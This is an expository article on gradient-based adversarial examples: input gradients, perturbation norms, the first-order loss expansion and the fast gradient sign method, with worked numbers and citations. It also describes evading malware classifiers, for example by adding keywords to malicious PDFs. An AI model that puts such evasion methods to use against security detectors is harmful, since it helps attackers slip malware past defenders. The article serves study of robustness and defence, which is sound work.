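# Adversarial examples from input gradients: the first-order view of small perturbations and image shifts

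## What an input gradient is and what counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person sees no relevant change. Many methods for making adversarial examples use the input gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to a small change in each coordinate of the input (for a picture, each pixel value). Security researchers call such attacks evasion. The attacker changes only the input, not the trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the data from which the model learns.

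### Differentiating by the weights and by the input

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns a label. A grey-scale picture of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or equivalently a point in 784-dimensional space. The classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it turns x into a probability for each label. The loss measures how poorly those probabilities fit the true label y. It is near zero when y gets a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

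The input gradient, written ∇ₓL, is the vector of derivatives of the loss L with respect to the input. An attacker computes it with the weights held fixed, then moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights instead, changing the weights to lower the loss on fixed examples.

A classifier with two inputs and two labels shows the whole calculation. It forms a score z = w·x and gives label 1 the probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When the true label is 1, the logistic loss is −ln σ(z). Take weights w = (2, −1) and input x = (0.5, 0.2):

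- The score is z = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.
- The probability of label 1 is σ(0.8) = 0.690, so the classifier is right, and the loss is 0.371.
- The derivative of the loss by the score is σ(z) − 1 = −0.310.
- The score changes by wᵢ for each unit of xᵢ, so the input gradient is −0.310 × (2, −1) = (−0.62, 0.31).

The weight gradient has the same factor, −0.310, but multiplies it by the input instead, which gives −0.310 × (0.5, 0.2) = (−0.155, −0.062). By the input gradient, raising the first coordinate by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0062, and raising the second by 0.01 increases the loss by about 0.0031. An attacker would therefore lower the first coordinate and raise the second. The label flips once z drops below 0, where the loss passes ln 2, or about 0.693.

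A deep network has many layers between input and score, and backpropagation handles them by applying the chain rule one layer at a time, from the output backwards. At each layer it yields the derivatives of the loss by that layer's units. Training combines these with the values that entered the layer to get the weight derivatives, and it can stop at the first layer. The attacker carries the product one step further, through the first layer's weights, and arrives at the pixels. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, write out the result for a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units:

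∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

Here g is the network's output, hₖ the output of hidden unit k, wₖ the weight from that unit to the output, and vₖᵢ the weight from input coordinate i to that unit. Each term in the sum corresponds to one path from the output back to coordinate i, and is the product of the output's slope, wₖ, the slope of hidden unit k, and vₖᵢ. The formula gives the gradient of the network's output, and differentiating a loss instead only adds one more factor at the front.

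One forward pass and one backward pass give all the derivatives, however many pixels there are. Estimating them by nudging each pixel value separately would take 784 extra forward passes for the small grey picture and 150,528 for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Because the input gradient takes so little computation, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, could compute it for every training example.

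### Perturbations, budgets and norms

An adversarial example has the form x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is the perturbation the attacker adds. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) splits the definition into two conditions: the classifier must label x + δ differently from x, and the two images must look alike. Anyone can check the first condition by running the classifier. The second has no exact definition, because that would require a formal account of human perception, so most researchers instead require δ to be small in a stated norm, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the attacker's budget.

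Three norms cover most of the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. They can disagree about which of two perturbations is larger, as these three changes to a 28 × 28 picture with pixel values from 0 to 1 show:

| Change to the picture | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
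| Every pixel changes by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 7.84 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A picture with a black left half and a white right half moves one pixel sideways | 1 | 5.3 | 28 |

A perturbation budget means little without the norm and the scale of the pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues argue for using ℓ∞ with images. An image file with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation smaller than that in every pixel. Other norms suit other kinds of data. For example, if an attacker may add only a limited number of words to an email, the ℓ1 norm of the change in word counts equals the number of words added.

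An attacker can either fix the budget and look for the perturbation that raises the loss most, or look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For the first approach, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) take the second approach in *Foolbox*, a software package that collects attacks, and measure a model's robustness by the average size of that smallest perturbation. They warn that finding the true minimum is close to impossible in practice and that every attack is a heuristic, so a failed attack can make a weak model look robust. This warning applies to both measures. They advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found.

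### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can compute

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label. The attacker raises the loss for the true label, the opposite of what training does. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and lowers the loss for t, so the step goes against the gradient ∇ₓL(x, t). The difference matters when many classes are similar. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted attack may only swap one for the other, whereas a targeted attack can aim to get a dog labelled as an aeroplane. They also note that a higher loss makes a wrong label more likely but does not guarantee one.

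An attacker's knowledge determines what they can compute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by this knowledge, as well as by the attacker's goals, objectives and capabilities. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights and can run backpropagation to the input as described above. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can still estimate the gradient by trying small changes, but the number of queries needed grows with the number of pixels. If the outputs are only labels, this method fails at a typical input because a small enough change doesn't alter the label. Rauber and colleagues call these three types of attack gradient-based, score-based and decision-based.

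An attacker without the model's weights can train a surrogate model on similar data, use the surrogate's input gradients to make adversarial examples, and submit them to the target. This works to the extent that examples made for one model also fool another, which is called transferability. White-box access is often unrealistic for an outsider, but Wiyatno and colleagues recommend testing against it because it approximates the worst case.

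### Two meanings of "translation"

In geometry, translating a point means adding a vector to it, so every perturbation from x to x + δ translates the input through the space of possible inputs. In image processing, "translation" usually means moving the picture's content sideways or up and down by some number of pixels, which is less ambiguously called an "image shift".

In papers about "translation attacks" or robustness to translation, "translation" usually means shifting the image. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) write T(I, Δ) for the image I shifted by the offset Δ, and their adversary can only replace I with a shifted copy from an allowed set. The adversary in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a paper about a vision transformer, likewise chooses a shift from a fixed grid.

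An image shift also moves the input point, by the vector δ = T(x, Δ) − x. The attacker chooses only the horizontal and vertical offsets, which together with the image determine δ. Whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give only 7 × 7 = 49 candidates, while any nonzero perturbation budget allows a continuum of perturbations.

The resulting δ can also be very large. In the last row of the table, one column of 28 pixels flips from one extreme to the other, so the ℓ∞ size is 1, the maximum possible, yet a person would hardly notice the change. The same shift changes nothing across a patch of uniform colour, so the pixel norm of a shift depends on how much edge and texture the picture contains. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that a small pixel distance is good evidence that two pictures look alike, but a large one is poor evidence that they look different. Resistance to small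 perturbations therefore does not carry over to attacks that move the picture, which need their own analysis.

### The first gradient-based attacks

Research on evasion predates the interest in deep networks. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces questions about the security of machine learning back to 2004, and describes early work showing that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. The gradient of a linear filter's score is its weight vector, which is the same at every input, so an attacker needs almost no calculus to find it.

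Biggio and colleagues extended evasion to any classifier with a differentiable score. The score g(x) is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious x⁰ and minimises g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, where d is a distance suited to the application. The algorithm takes a small step against the gradient, returns to the edge of the allowed region if the step has left it, and repeats until progress stops. The attacker keeps lowering g(x) after crossing the decision boundary so that the input is misclassified with high confidence. If the input barely crossed, the defender could catch it by moving the threshold slightly.

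In one illustration, the attack altered a handwritten 3 until a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, labelled it a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. A more serious test used malware in PDF files, which the classifiers recognised by counting keywords. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding between 5 and 10 was almost always enough to evade the linear support vector machine when it was set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker using a surrogate model trained on just 100 samples did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the target.

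Neural networks appeared much harder to evade because their output was almost flat far from the decision boundary. In the formula above, g(1 − g) is close to 0 when g is close to 1, so for many files the descent could not begin. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the input towards regions where legitimate files are common, and evasion rates rose. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are open to evasion.

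Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the problem to deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Where Biggio and colleagues had fixed the distance and minimised the score, Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label l and minimised the distance. They sought the smallest ‖δ‖₂ such that the classifier assigns l to x + δ and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they minimised

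c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, l)

under the same limits on the pixels. The constant c sets the price of a larger perturbation. If it is too high, the optimiser leaves the picture nearly untouched and the label does not change; if it is too low, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. A line search over c looks for the value that gives the smallest successful perturbation. (The paper speaks of the minimum c, which makes sense only if c multiplies the loss instead of the distance.) For each c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses a record of recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the function it is minimising. The "box" is the permitted range of pixel values.

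The search succeeded on every sample. For AlexNet, then a leading image network, the average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or under two grey levels out of 255, and the network classified all the altered pictures in the paper's illustration as "ostrich". The comparison with random noise is more relevant to the use of gradients. On handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a small network with two hidden layers to 0%, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same training images. The errors therefore depended on the direction of the perturbation, which random sampling almost never finds.

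The method was slow because L-BFGS takes many steps, each step needs at least one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the line search repeats the whole run for several values of c. This process produces only one adversarial example, for one picture and one target label. Wiyatno and colleagues report that DeepFool, a later iterative attack, ran more than 30 times faster and found slightly smaller perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues had also tried training on adversarial examples to make networks more robust, but this was too slow to be practical because the optimisation had to be rerun as the weights changed. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues made such training practical with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient and one step.

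## The first-order expansion of the loss and the best small step

An attack that computes one gradient and takes one step needs a rule for turning the gradient into the step. The usual rule comes from approximating the loss near x by a linear function of the perturbation δ, then choosing the δ within the budget that makes this function largest. For any loss that is differentiable at x,

L(x + δ) = L(x) + ∇L · δ + R(δ)

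L(x) is the loss on the original input. ∇L is short for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y), and the linear term ∇L · δ is its inner product with the perturbation, which is the sum over all coordinates of the derivative ∂ᵢL times the change δᵢ. R(δ) is the remainder, which depends on how much the gradient changes between x and x + δ. The first-order expansion keeps L(x) + ∇L · δ and drops R(δ).

Dropping the remainder makes the attacker's problem much easier. Maximising the true loss over all perturbations within a budget is generally a non-convex problem. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) note in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* that an exact solution is hard to find even for linear regression. The linear term, however, has a closed-form maximiser under each of the usual norms. For a targeted attack, the same formulas apply to ∇ₓL(x, t) with the sign reversed.

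### The best step under each budget

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each coordinate can change by up to ε regardless of what the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise each product ∂ᵢL · δᵢ separately. With δᵢ between −ε and ε, the product can't exceed ε|∂ᵢL|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ = ε · sign(∂ᵢL). The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε · sign(∇L), with a linear term of ε · Σᵢ|∂ᵢL| = ε‖∇L‖₁

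A coordinate whose derivative is exactly zero contributes nothing to the linear term, so it can change by any allowed amount. Lyu and colleagues leave it unchanged by defining sign(0) as 0.

An ℓ2 budget limits the length of δ, so a larger change to one coordinate leaves less for the others. The inner product equals ‖∇L‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. It is largest when δ has the full length ε and points along the gradient, so that cos θ = 1:

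δ = ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂, with a linear term of ε‖∇L‖₂

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) gives this step as ε∇L, without dividing by the norm. That vector has length ε‖∇L‖₂, so it is longer than the allowed ε if the gradient's norm is above 1 and shorter if the norm is below 1. The simplest gradient attack in the Foolbox package also adds a multiple of the unnormalized gradient, but as Rauber and colleagues describe it, the attack searches for the smallest multiple that changes the label, so the gradient's length doesn't matter.

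Under an ℓ1 budget, the absolute changes can add up to at most ε. Let j be the coordinate with the largest absolute derivative. Replacing every |∂ᵢL| by |∂ⱼL| can only increase the sum, so

Σᵢ ∂ᵢL · δᵢ ≤ Σᵢ |∂ᵢL| · |δᵢ| ≤ |∂ⱼL| · Σᵢ|δᵢ| ≤ ε|∂ⱼL| = ε‖∇L‖∞

The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on coordinate j, moving it in the direction of its derivative's sign. If several coordinates tie for the largest derivative in absolute value, any split of the budget among them works equally well.

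Hölder's inequality covers all of these cases. For any p between 1 and ∞, define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1, taking 1/∞ as 0. The inequality states that ∇L · δ ≤ ‖∇L‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, so no perturbation with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε can make the linear term larger than ε‖∇L‖_q. The ℓq norm is the dual norm of the ℓp norm: by definition, it is the largest inner product that the gradient has with any vector of ℓp size at most 1. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) uses this definition to prove the general rule in a few lines. Lyu and colleagues derive the step itself with Lagrange multipliers:

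δᵢ = ε · sign(∂ᵢL) · (|∂ᵢL| / ‖∇L‖_q)^(1/(p−1))

The exponent 1/(p − 1) controls how strongly the step favours coordinates with large derivatives. If one derivative is twice as large as another, its coordinate changes twice as much when p = 2, four times as much when p = 1.5, and 1,024 times as much when p = 1.1. As p approaches 1, the share of every coordinate except the one with the largest derivative goes to zero, which gives the ℓ1 step. As p grows towards ∞, the exponent goes to zero, and all coordinates with nonzero derivatives change by the same amount.

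### The three steps in numbers

The two-coordinate classifier from the previous section had weights (2, −1), input (0.5, 0.2), a loss of 0.371 and an input gradient of (−0.62, 0.31). For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the best step is (−0.1, +0.1). This perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 0.141 and an ℓ1 size of 0.2, and using these as the other two budgets allows a comparison:

| Budget | Best step | Predicted increase in loss | True increase |
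|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| ℓ2, 0.141 | (−0.126, +0.063) | 0.098 | 0.109 |
| ℓ1, 0.2 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.124 | 0.142 |

The predicted increase in loss is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. For the ℓ∞ step, that is 0.1 × (0.62 + 0.31) = 0.093. The step (−0.1, +0.1) is allowed under all three budgets, so the best ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps must give at least as large a predicted increase. Here they give a larger one because they put more of the change on the first coordinate, where the derivative is larger in magnitude.

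With d coordinates, the corresponding budgets are ε for ℓ∞, ε√d for ℓ2 and εd for ℓ1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) proposes this scaling because it keeps the typical change per pixel the same across norms. Researchers usually choose smaller ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures with 3,072 input values each, *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives standard budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, and uses 12 for ℓ1. Scaling up 8/255 would give 1.74 for ℓ2 and 96 for ℓ1. A model's robust accuracies under the usual budgets therefore don't show which norm it handles best.

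The limits on pixel values also affect the ℓ1 step. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing a single value can't use up a budget of 12. Croce and Hein prove that the best step then takes the coordinates in decreasing order of absolute derivative and moves each value to 0 or 1, whichever raises the linear term, until the budget runs out. For an image with uniformly random pixel values, they find that this step changes more than 2ε values on average over a reasonable range of budgets, or more than 24 at ε = 12. The number of values changed per step matters more if the attacker takes many steps. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) rejects the pure ℓ1 step as inefficient because each iteration would change only one coordinate. The ℓ∞ case is simpler, since clipping each coordinate of the sign step to the permitted range still gives the best allowed step.

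### How large the remainder is

If the loss has second derivatives, the main part of the remainder is ½ δᵀHδ. H is the Hessian with respect to the input, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of ∂ᵢL with respect to xⱼ. It measures the curvature of the loss. For the logistic loss with score z = w·x,

H = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) · wwᵀ, so ½ δᵀHδ = ½ σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) · (w·δ)²

At the example input, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is 0.690 × 0.310 = 0.214, and the ℓ∞ step changes the score by w·δ = −0.3. The second-order term is therefore ½ × 0.214 × 0.09 = 0.0096. Adding it to the linear prediction of 0.0930 gives 0.1026, while the true increase in the loss is 0.1030. The remaining 0.0004 comes from third and higher derivatives.

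The linear term grows in proportion to ε, but the second-order term grows with ε². Repeating the sign step with different budgets shows the effect:

| ℓ∞ budget | Predicted increase | True increase | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0093 | 0.0094 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0465 | 0.0490 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.0930 | 0.1030 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.465 | 0.732 | 0.267 |

Halving the budget ε from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the remainder to a quarter of its size. The remainder's share of the true increase in loss falls from about 10% to 5%, and this share tends to zero as ε does.

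In this example, only the size of the predicted increase is wrong. The loss depends on the input only through z and falls as z rises, so the perturbation that lowers z the most also raises the loss the most, whatever the budget. A deep network has no such single linear score, so the direction of the step can be wrong too. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that, for a smooth loss, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps still produce a loss within order ε² of the highest that any perturbation in the budget can reach.

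To turn "of order ε²" into a number, one needs a limit on how fast the gradient can change. The gradient is Lipschitz with constant β if moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr, with both changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. Moving from x to x + δ along a straight line and adding up the changes in the loss gives

R(δ) = ∫₀¹ (∇L(x + tδ) − ∇L(x)) · δ dt

After a fraction t of the way, the gradient has changed by at most βt‖δ‖₂, so the integrand is at most βt‖δ‖₂². Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

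|R(δ)| ≤ (β/2) ‖δ‖₂²

This is a standard lemma in optimisation, and *Convex Optimization* (2014) proves it in the same way. In the example, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is at most ¼ and ‖w‖₂² is 5, so β = 1.25 is valid at every input. With ‖δ‖₂² = 0.02, the bound is 0.0125, slightly above the actual remainder of 0.0100.

A useful β is much harder to find for a deep network. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives bounds on the eigenvalues of the Hessian for networks with differentiable activation functions, but warns that these bounds can be large for deep networks trained without regularisation, which makes the guarantees weak. Many image networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, u) for an input u and have a kink at 0. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear functions of the input, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but the gradient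 jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and no finite β holds across a jump. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) deals with this by comparing gradients at two points a small but finite distance apart, so the difference includes any jumps between them.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, bound the loss without using second derivatives. They define ω(ε) as the largest remainder of the first-order expansion over all inputs and all perturbations of size up to ε. The loss after any such perturbation is then at most L(x) + ε‖∇L‖_q + ω(ε). They note that ω(ε) can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks, so they estimate it from samples for other networks.

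### Why a fixed budget comes with no guarantee

The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, and it alone does not bound the loss a distance ε away. Consider a loss with one input coordinate, L = 1 + sin(100δ). Its slope at δ = 0 is 100, so the linear prediction for a step of 8/255 is an increase of 3.14. However, the sine completes about half a cycle over that step, so the loss returns to 1.00. A step of 0.047 in the same direction would reduce the loss to 0, its minimum. The linear prediction becomes exact as ε tends to zero, but 8/255 is far too large a step for a loss that curves this quickly.

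A small gradient does not guarantee that a model is hard to attack. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) estimates the change in a model's output under a perturbation δ as ‖δ‖₂ · ‖∇f‖₂ · (1 + ‖δ‖₂ · C), where f is the output and C is its curvature relative to its gradient. If two models have equally small gradients at x, the one with the larger C is easier to attack because its gradient can grow quickly as the input moves away from x. Whether the linear term dominates at a realistic perturbation budget therefore has to be tested empirically.

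Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training many copies of a small convolutional network, some with a penalty on the norm of the input gradient and others on one-step or multi-step attacks. They then attacked each network with a multi-step method. A network's average gradient norm almost completely determined how vulnerable it was, regardless of the training method, and the gradient penalties gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training on multi-step attacks. From this they concluded that most of the vulnerability is a first-order effect. Their attack budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255, so the experiment supports the linear prediction at a small budget, where the remainder tends to be smaller. At larger budgets, curvature causes one-step attacks to fail, as described in the later discussion of multi-step attacks.

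### Why random noise of the same size does so little

Suppose each coordinate of δ is +ε or −ε with equal probability. This noise has the same ℓ∞ size as the sign step, but each product ∂ᵢL · δᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the linear term averages zero. Its typical size (standard deviation) is ε‖∇L‖₂, while the sign step's linear term is ε‖∇L‖₁. If the derivatives with respect to all 784 pixels of a small grey image have the same magnitude, the sign step's linear term is 28 times the typical size for noise. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain, the coordinates' contributions add up in an attack and largely cancel in random noise. This fits the results of Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, where noise larger than the adversarial perturbations caused no errors.

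Under an ℓ2 budget, the first-order change in the loss depends on the angle between the step and the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the typical inner product of two random unit vectors with 3,072 coordinates at about 1/√3,072, or 0.02. A step in a random direction therefore typically changes the loss by about 2% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half the time it lowers the loss.

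Noise does change the loss slightly on average, through the curvature. If the coordinates of δ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average of the second-order term is (s²/2) times the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) derives the same formula for Gaussian noise added to a model's weights. In the two-coordinate example, the trace is 0.214 × 5 = 1.07, so noise of ±0.1 in each coordinate should raise the loss by 0.0053 on average. The true loss, averaged over the four possible perturbations (±0.1, ±0.1), rises by the same amount, about a twentieth of the 0.103 increase from the sign step.

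A perturbation can fool a classifier without closely matching the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, took the signs of a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates from the true gradient and set the rest at random. One step with ε = 0.05 still made the classifier get more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures wrong. To first order, the random signs contribute nothing on average, so this perturbation achieves about a fifth of the largest possible increase in the loss.

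### A higher loss is not yet a wrong label

The sign step with a budget of 0.1 raises the loss in the example by more than a quarter, from 0.371 to 0.474, but the probability of label 1 falls only from 0.690 to 0.622, so the classifier is still right. Finlay and Oberman point out that an attack with a fixed budget can miss an adversarial example just outside that budget.

With K > 2 labels, the two-label threshold of ln 2, or 0.693, is no longer exact. The prediction is still always right when the loss is below ln 2, because the true label has more than half of the probability. If the loss is above ln K, the true label has a probability below 1/K, so another label must have a higher one and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, whether the prediction is right depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this range runs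 from 0.693 to 6.9.

The linear prediction also gives an estimate of the budget needed to change the label. The example's loss must rise from 0.371 to 0.693, an increase of 0.322. Each unit of ℓ∞ budget adds 0.93 to first order, so the estimate is 0.322 / 0.93 = 0.346. The label actually changes at 0.267, because curvature makes the loss rise faster than predicted. Including the second-order term corrects most of this kind of error. For an ℓ2 budget, the linear estimate is 0.465 and the true value is 0.358, while the quadratic formula of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gives 0.363.

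Linearising a quantity whose sign decides the label can work better than linearising the loss. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) divides such a quantity by the dual norm of its gradient to estimate, to first order, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In the example, the score z = 0.8 has gradient w = (2, −1), and the estimate 0.8 / 3 = 0.267 is exact because the score is linear. For several labels, Finlay and Oberman similarly use the highest output among the wrong labels minus the output for the right one.

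To guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, one has to allow for the largest possible remainder. Finlay and Oberman show that an input is safe up to size ε if

L(x) + ε‖∇L‖_q + ω(ε) ≤ L₀

where L₀ is the loss below which the label is certain to be right. In the example, ω(ε) is at most 1.125ε² for an ℓ∞ budget, which guarantees the label up to ε = 0.263, just short of the true 0.267. A cruder guarantee uses only the steepest slope that the loss has at any input. The dual norm of the gradient never exceeds 3 here, so the label is safe up to 0.322 / 3 = 0.107. Cisse and colleagues bound the loss under attack with a global constant of this kind, and note that for a deep network it can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

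Scaling the weights changes the loss and its gradient but leaves every label the same. If the weights in the example are ten times larger, the score is 8, the loss is 0.0003 and the input gradient shrinks to (−0.0067, 0.0034). The linear estimate of the budget needed to change the label rises to 69, even though pixel values only run from 0 to 1 and the label still changes at 0.267. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed a related effect during training. From about the 40th pass through the training data, the average test loss rose while the test error rate kept falling.

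## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks a model with a single step, the best ℓ∞ step of the first-order expansion. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it as a fast replacement for the L-BFGS search, and researchers still report results for it in 2026. The attacker needs a model they can differentiate, an input x with its true label y, and a budget ε.

### The algorithm, its cost and its variants

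1. Run x forward through the model to get a probability for each label.
2. Compute the loss L(x, y).
3. Backpropagate from the loss to the input, with the weights fixed, to get the input gradient g.
4. Replace each coordinate of g with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
5. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to x.
6. Clip every coordinate to its valid range, such as 0 to 1 for pixel values.

With ε = 0.1, line 5 moves a pixel with value 0.95 and a positive derivative to 1.05, and line 6 clips it to 1. The original paper has no clipping step, but Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) offer it as an option in their collection of reference attacks, described in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*.

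Their printed formula for FGSM leaves out the sign and adds ε times the raw gradient. In the earlier example with weights ten times larger, the gradient was (−0.0067, 0.0034), so with ε = 0.1 the raw gradient would move the first coordinate by only 0.0007. The sign step moves it by 0.1, however large or small the gradient is.

Lines 1 to 3 take one forward and one backward pass, and the rest takes almost no compute. Checking whether the attack worked takes one more forward pass. An attack with 20 gradient steps takes about 20 times as much compute.

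FGSM saves even more computation when someone wants results for many budgets, because the gradient in line 3 doesn't depend on ε. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for budgets from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01. Testing all these budgets with FGSM takes only one backward pass per picture and one forward pass per budget, whereas a multi-step attack has to start again for each budget.

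For a targeted attack on label t, line 2 uses L(x, t) and line 5 subtracts the step instead of adding it. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a related method on CIFAR-10, starting from random noise and taking one step towards a chosen class. Averaged over the ten classes, 75.3% of the steps succeeded. Frogs and trucks worked every time, while aeroplanes worked only 24.7% of the time. (The text of the paper describes a step along the raw gradient of the class probability, and a figure caption describes a sign step.)

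The ℓ2 version replaces line 4 with g/‖g‖₂. Clipping a pixel to its valid range then leaves part of the ℓ2 budget unused, which the attacker could have used on other pixels. Clipping doesn't have this drawback in the ℓ∞ case.

### Exact for two labels, approximate for most models

For binary logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the budget. Write the true label as y = +1 or −1 and let m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which rises as m falls. The FGSM step, δ = −εy · sign(w), lowers m by ε‖w‖₁, the most that the budget allows, so the highest loss within the budget is

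ln(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

and some perturbation changes the label exactly when m < ε‖w‖₁. (The corresponding formula in the original paper multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for y = +1.) Only the perturbation is exact here, not the linear prediction of the loss.

With three or more labels, the step can miss an adversarial example even if all the scores are linear. Suppose label A is correct, with a score 0.30 above B's and 0.55 above C's. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂), with a budget of 0.1, changes B's score relative to A's by 2δ₁ − 2δ₂ and C's score relative to A's by −5δ₁.

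| Step | B's gain (needs 0.30) | C's gain (needs 0.55) | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.841 | A |
| FGSM: (−0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.990 | A |
| Targeted FGSM towards B: (+0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.898 | B |

FGSM finds the highest loss possible within this budget, but the classifier still predicts the correct label. The gradient of the loss combines the directions that favour B and C, weighted by their probabilities, and here the term for C determines the sign of δ₁. An attacker can avoid this problem by running the targeted version once for each wrong label, which takes one backward pass each time.

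A deep network's scores are not linear in the input, so the derivative with respect to a pixel may change sign partway along the step. FGSM computes the gradient only at the original input and does not detect such changes. How much this matters varies between models. For one picture of a 4, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's ten scores against ε along the FGSM direction and found them close to piecewise linear, so a single gradient was a good guide over a long distance.

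### The original tests

Most of the early experiments used MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25. Several used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of a set of linear functions of its inputs.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
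| Twelve maxout networks combined | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (a deep Boltzmann machine) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% on the unaltered 3s and 7s. Since FGSM is exact for this model, no other perturbation of the same ℓ∞ size could have made it misclassify the roughly 1% of pictures that it still got right after the FGSM perturbation.

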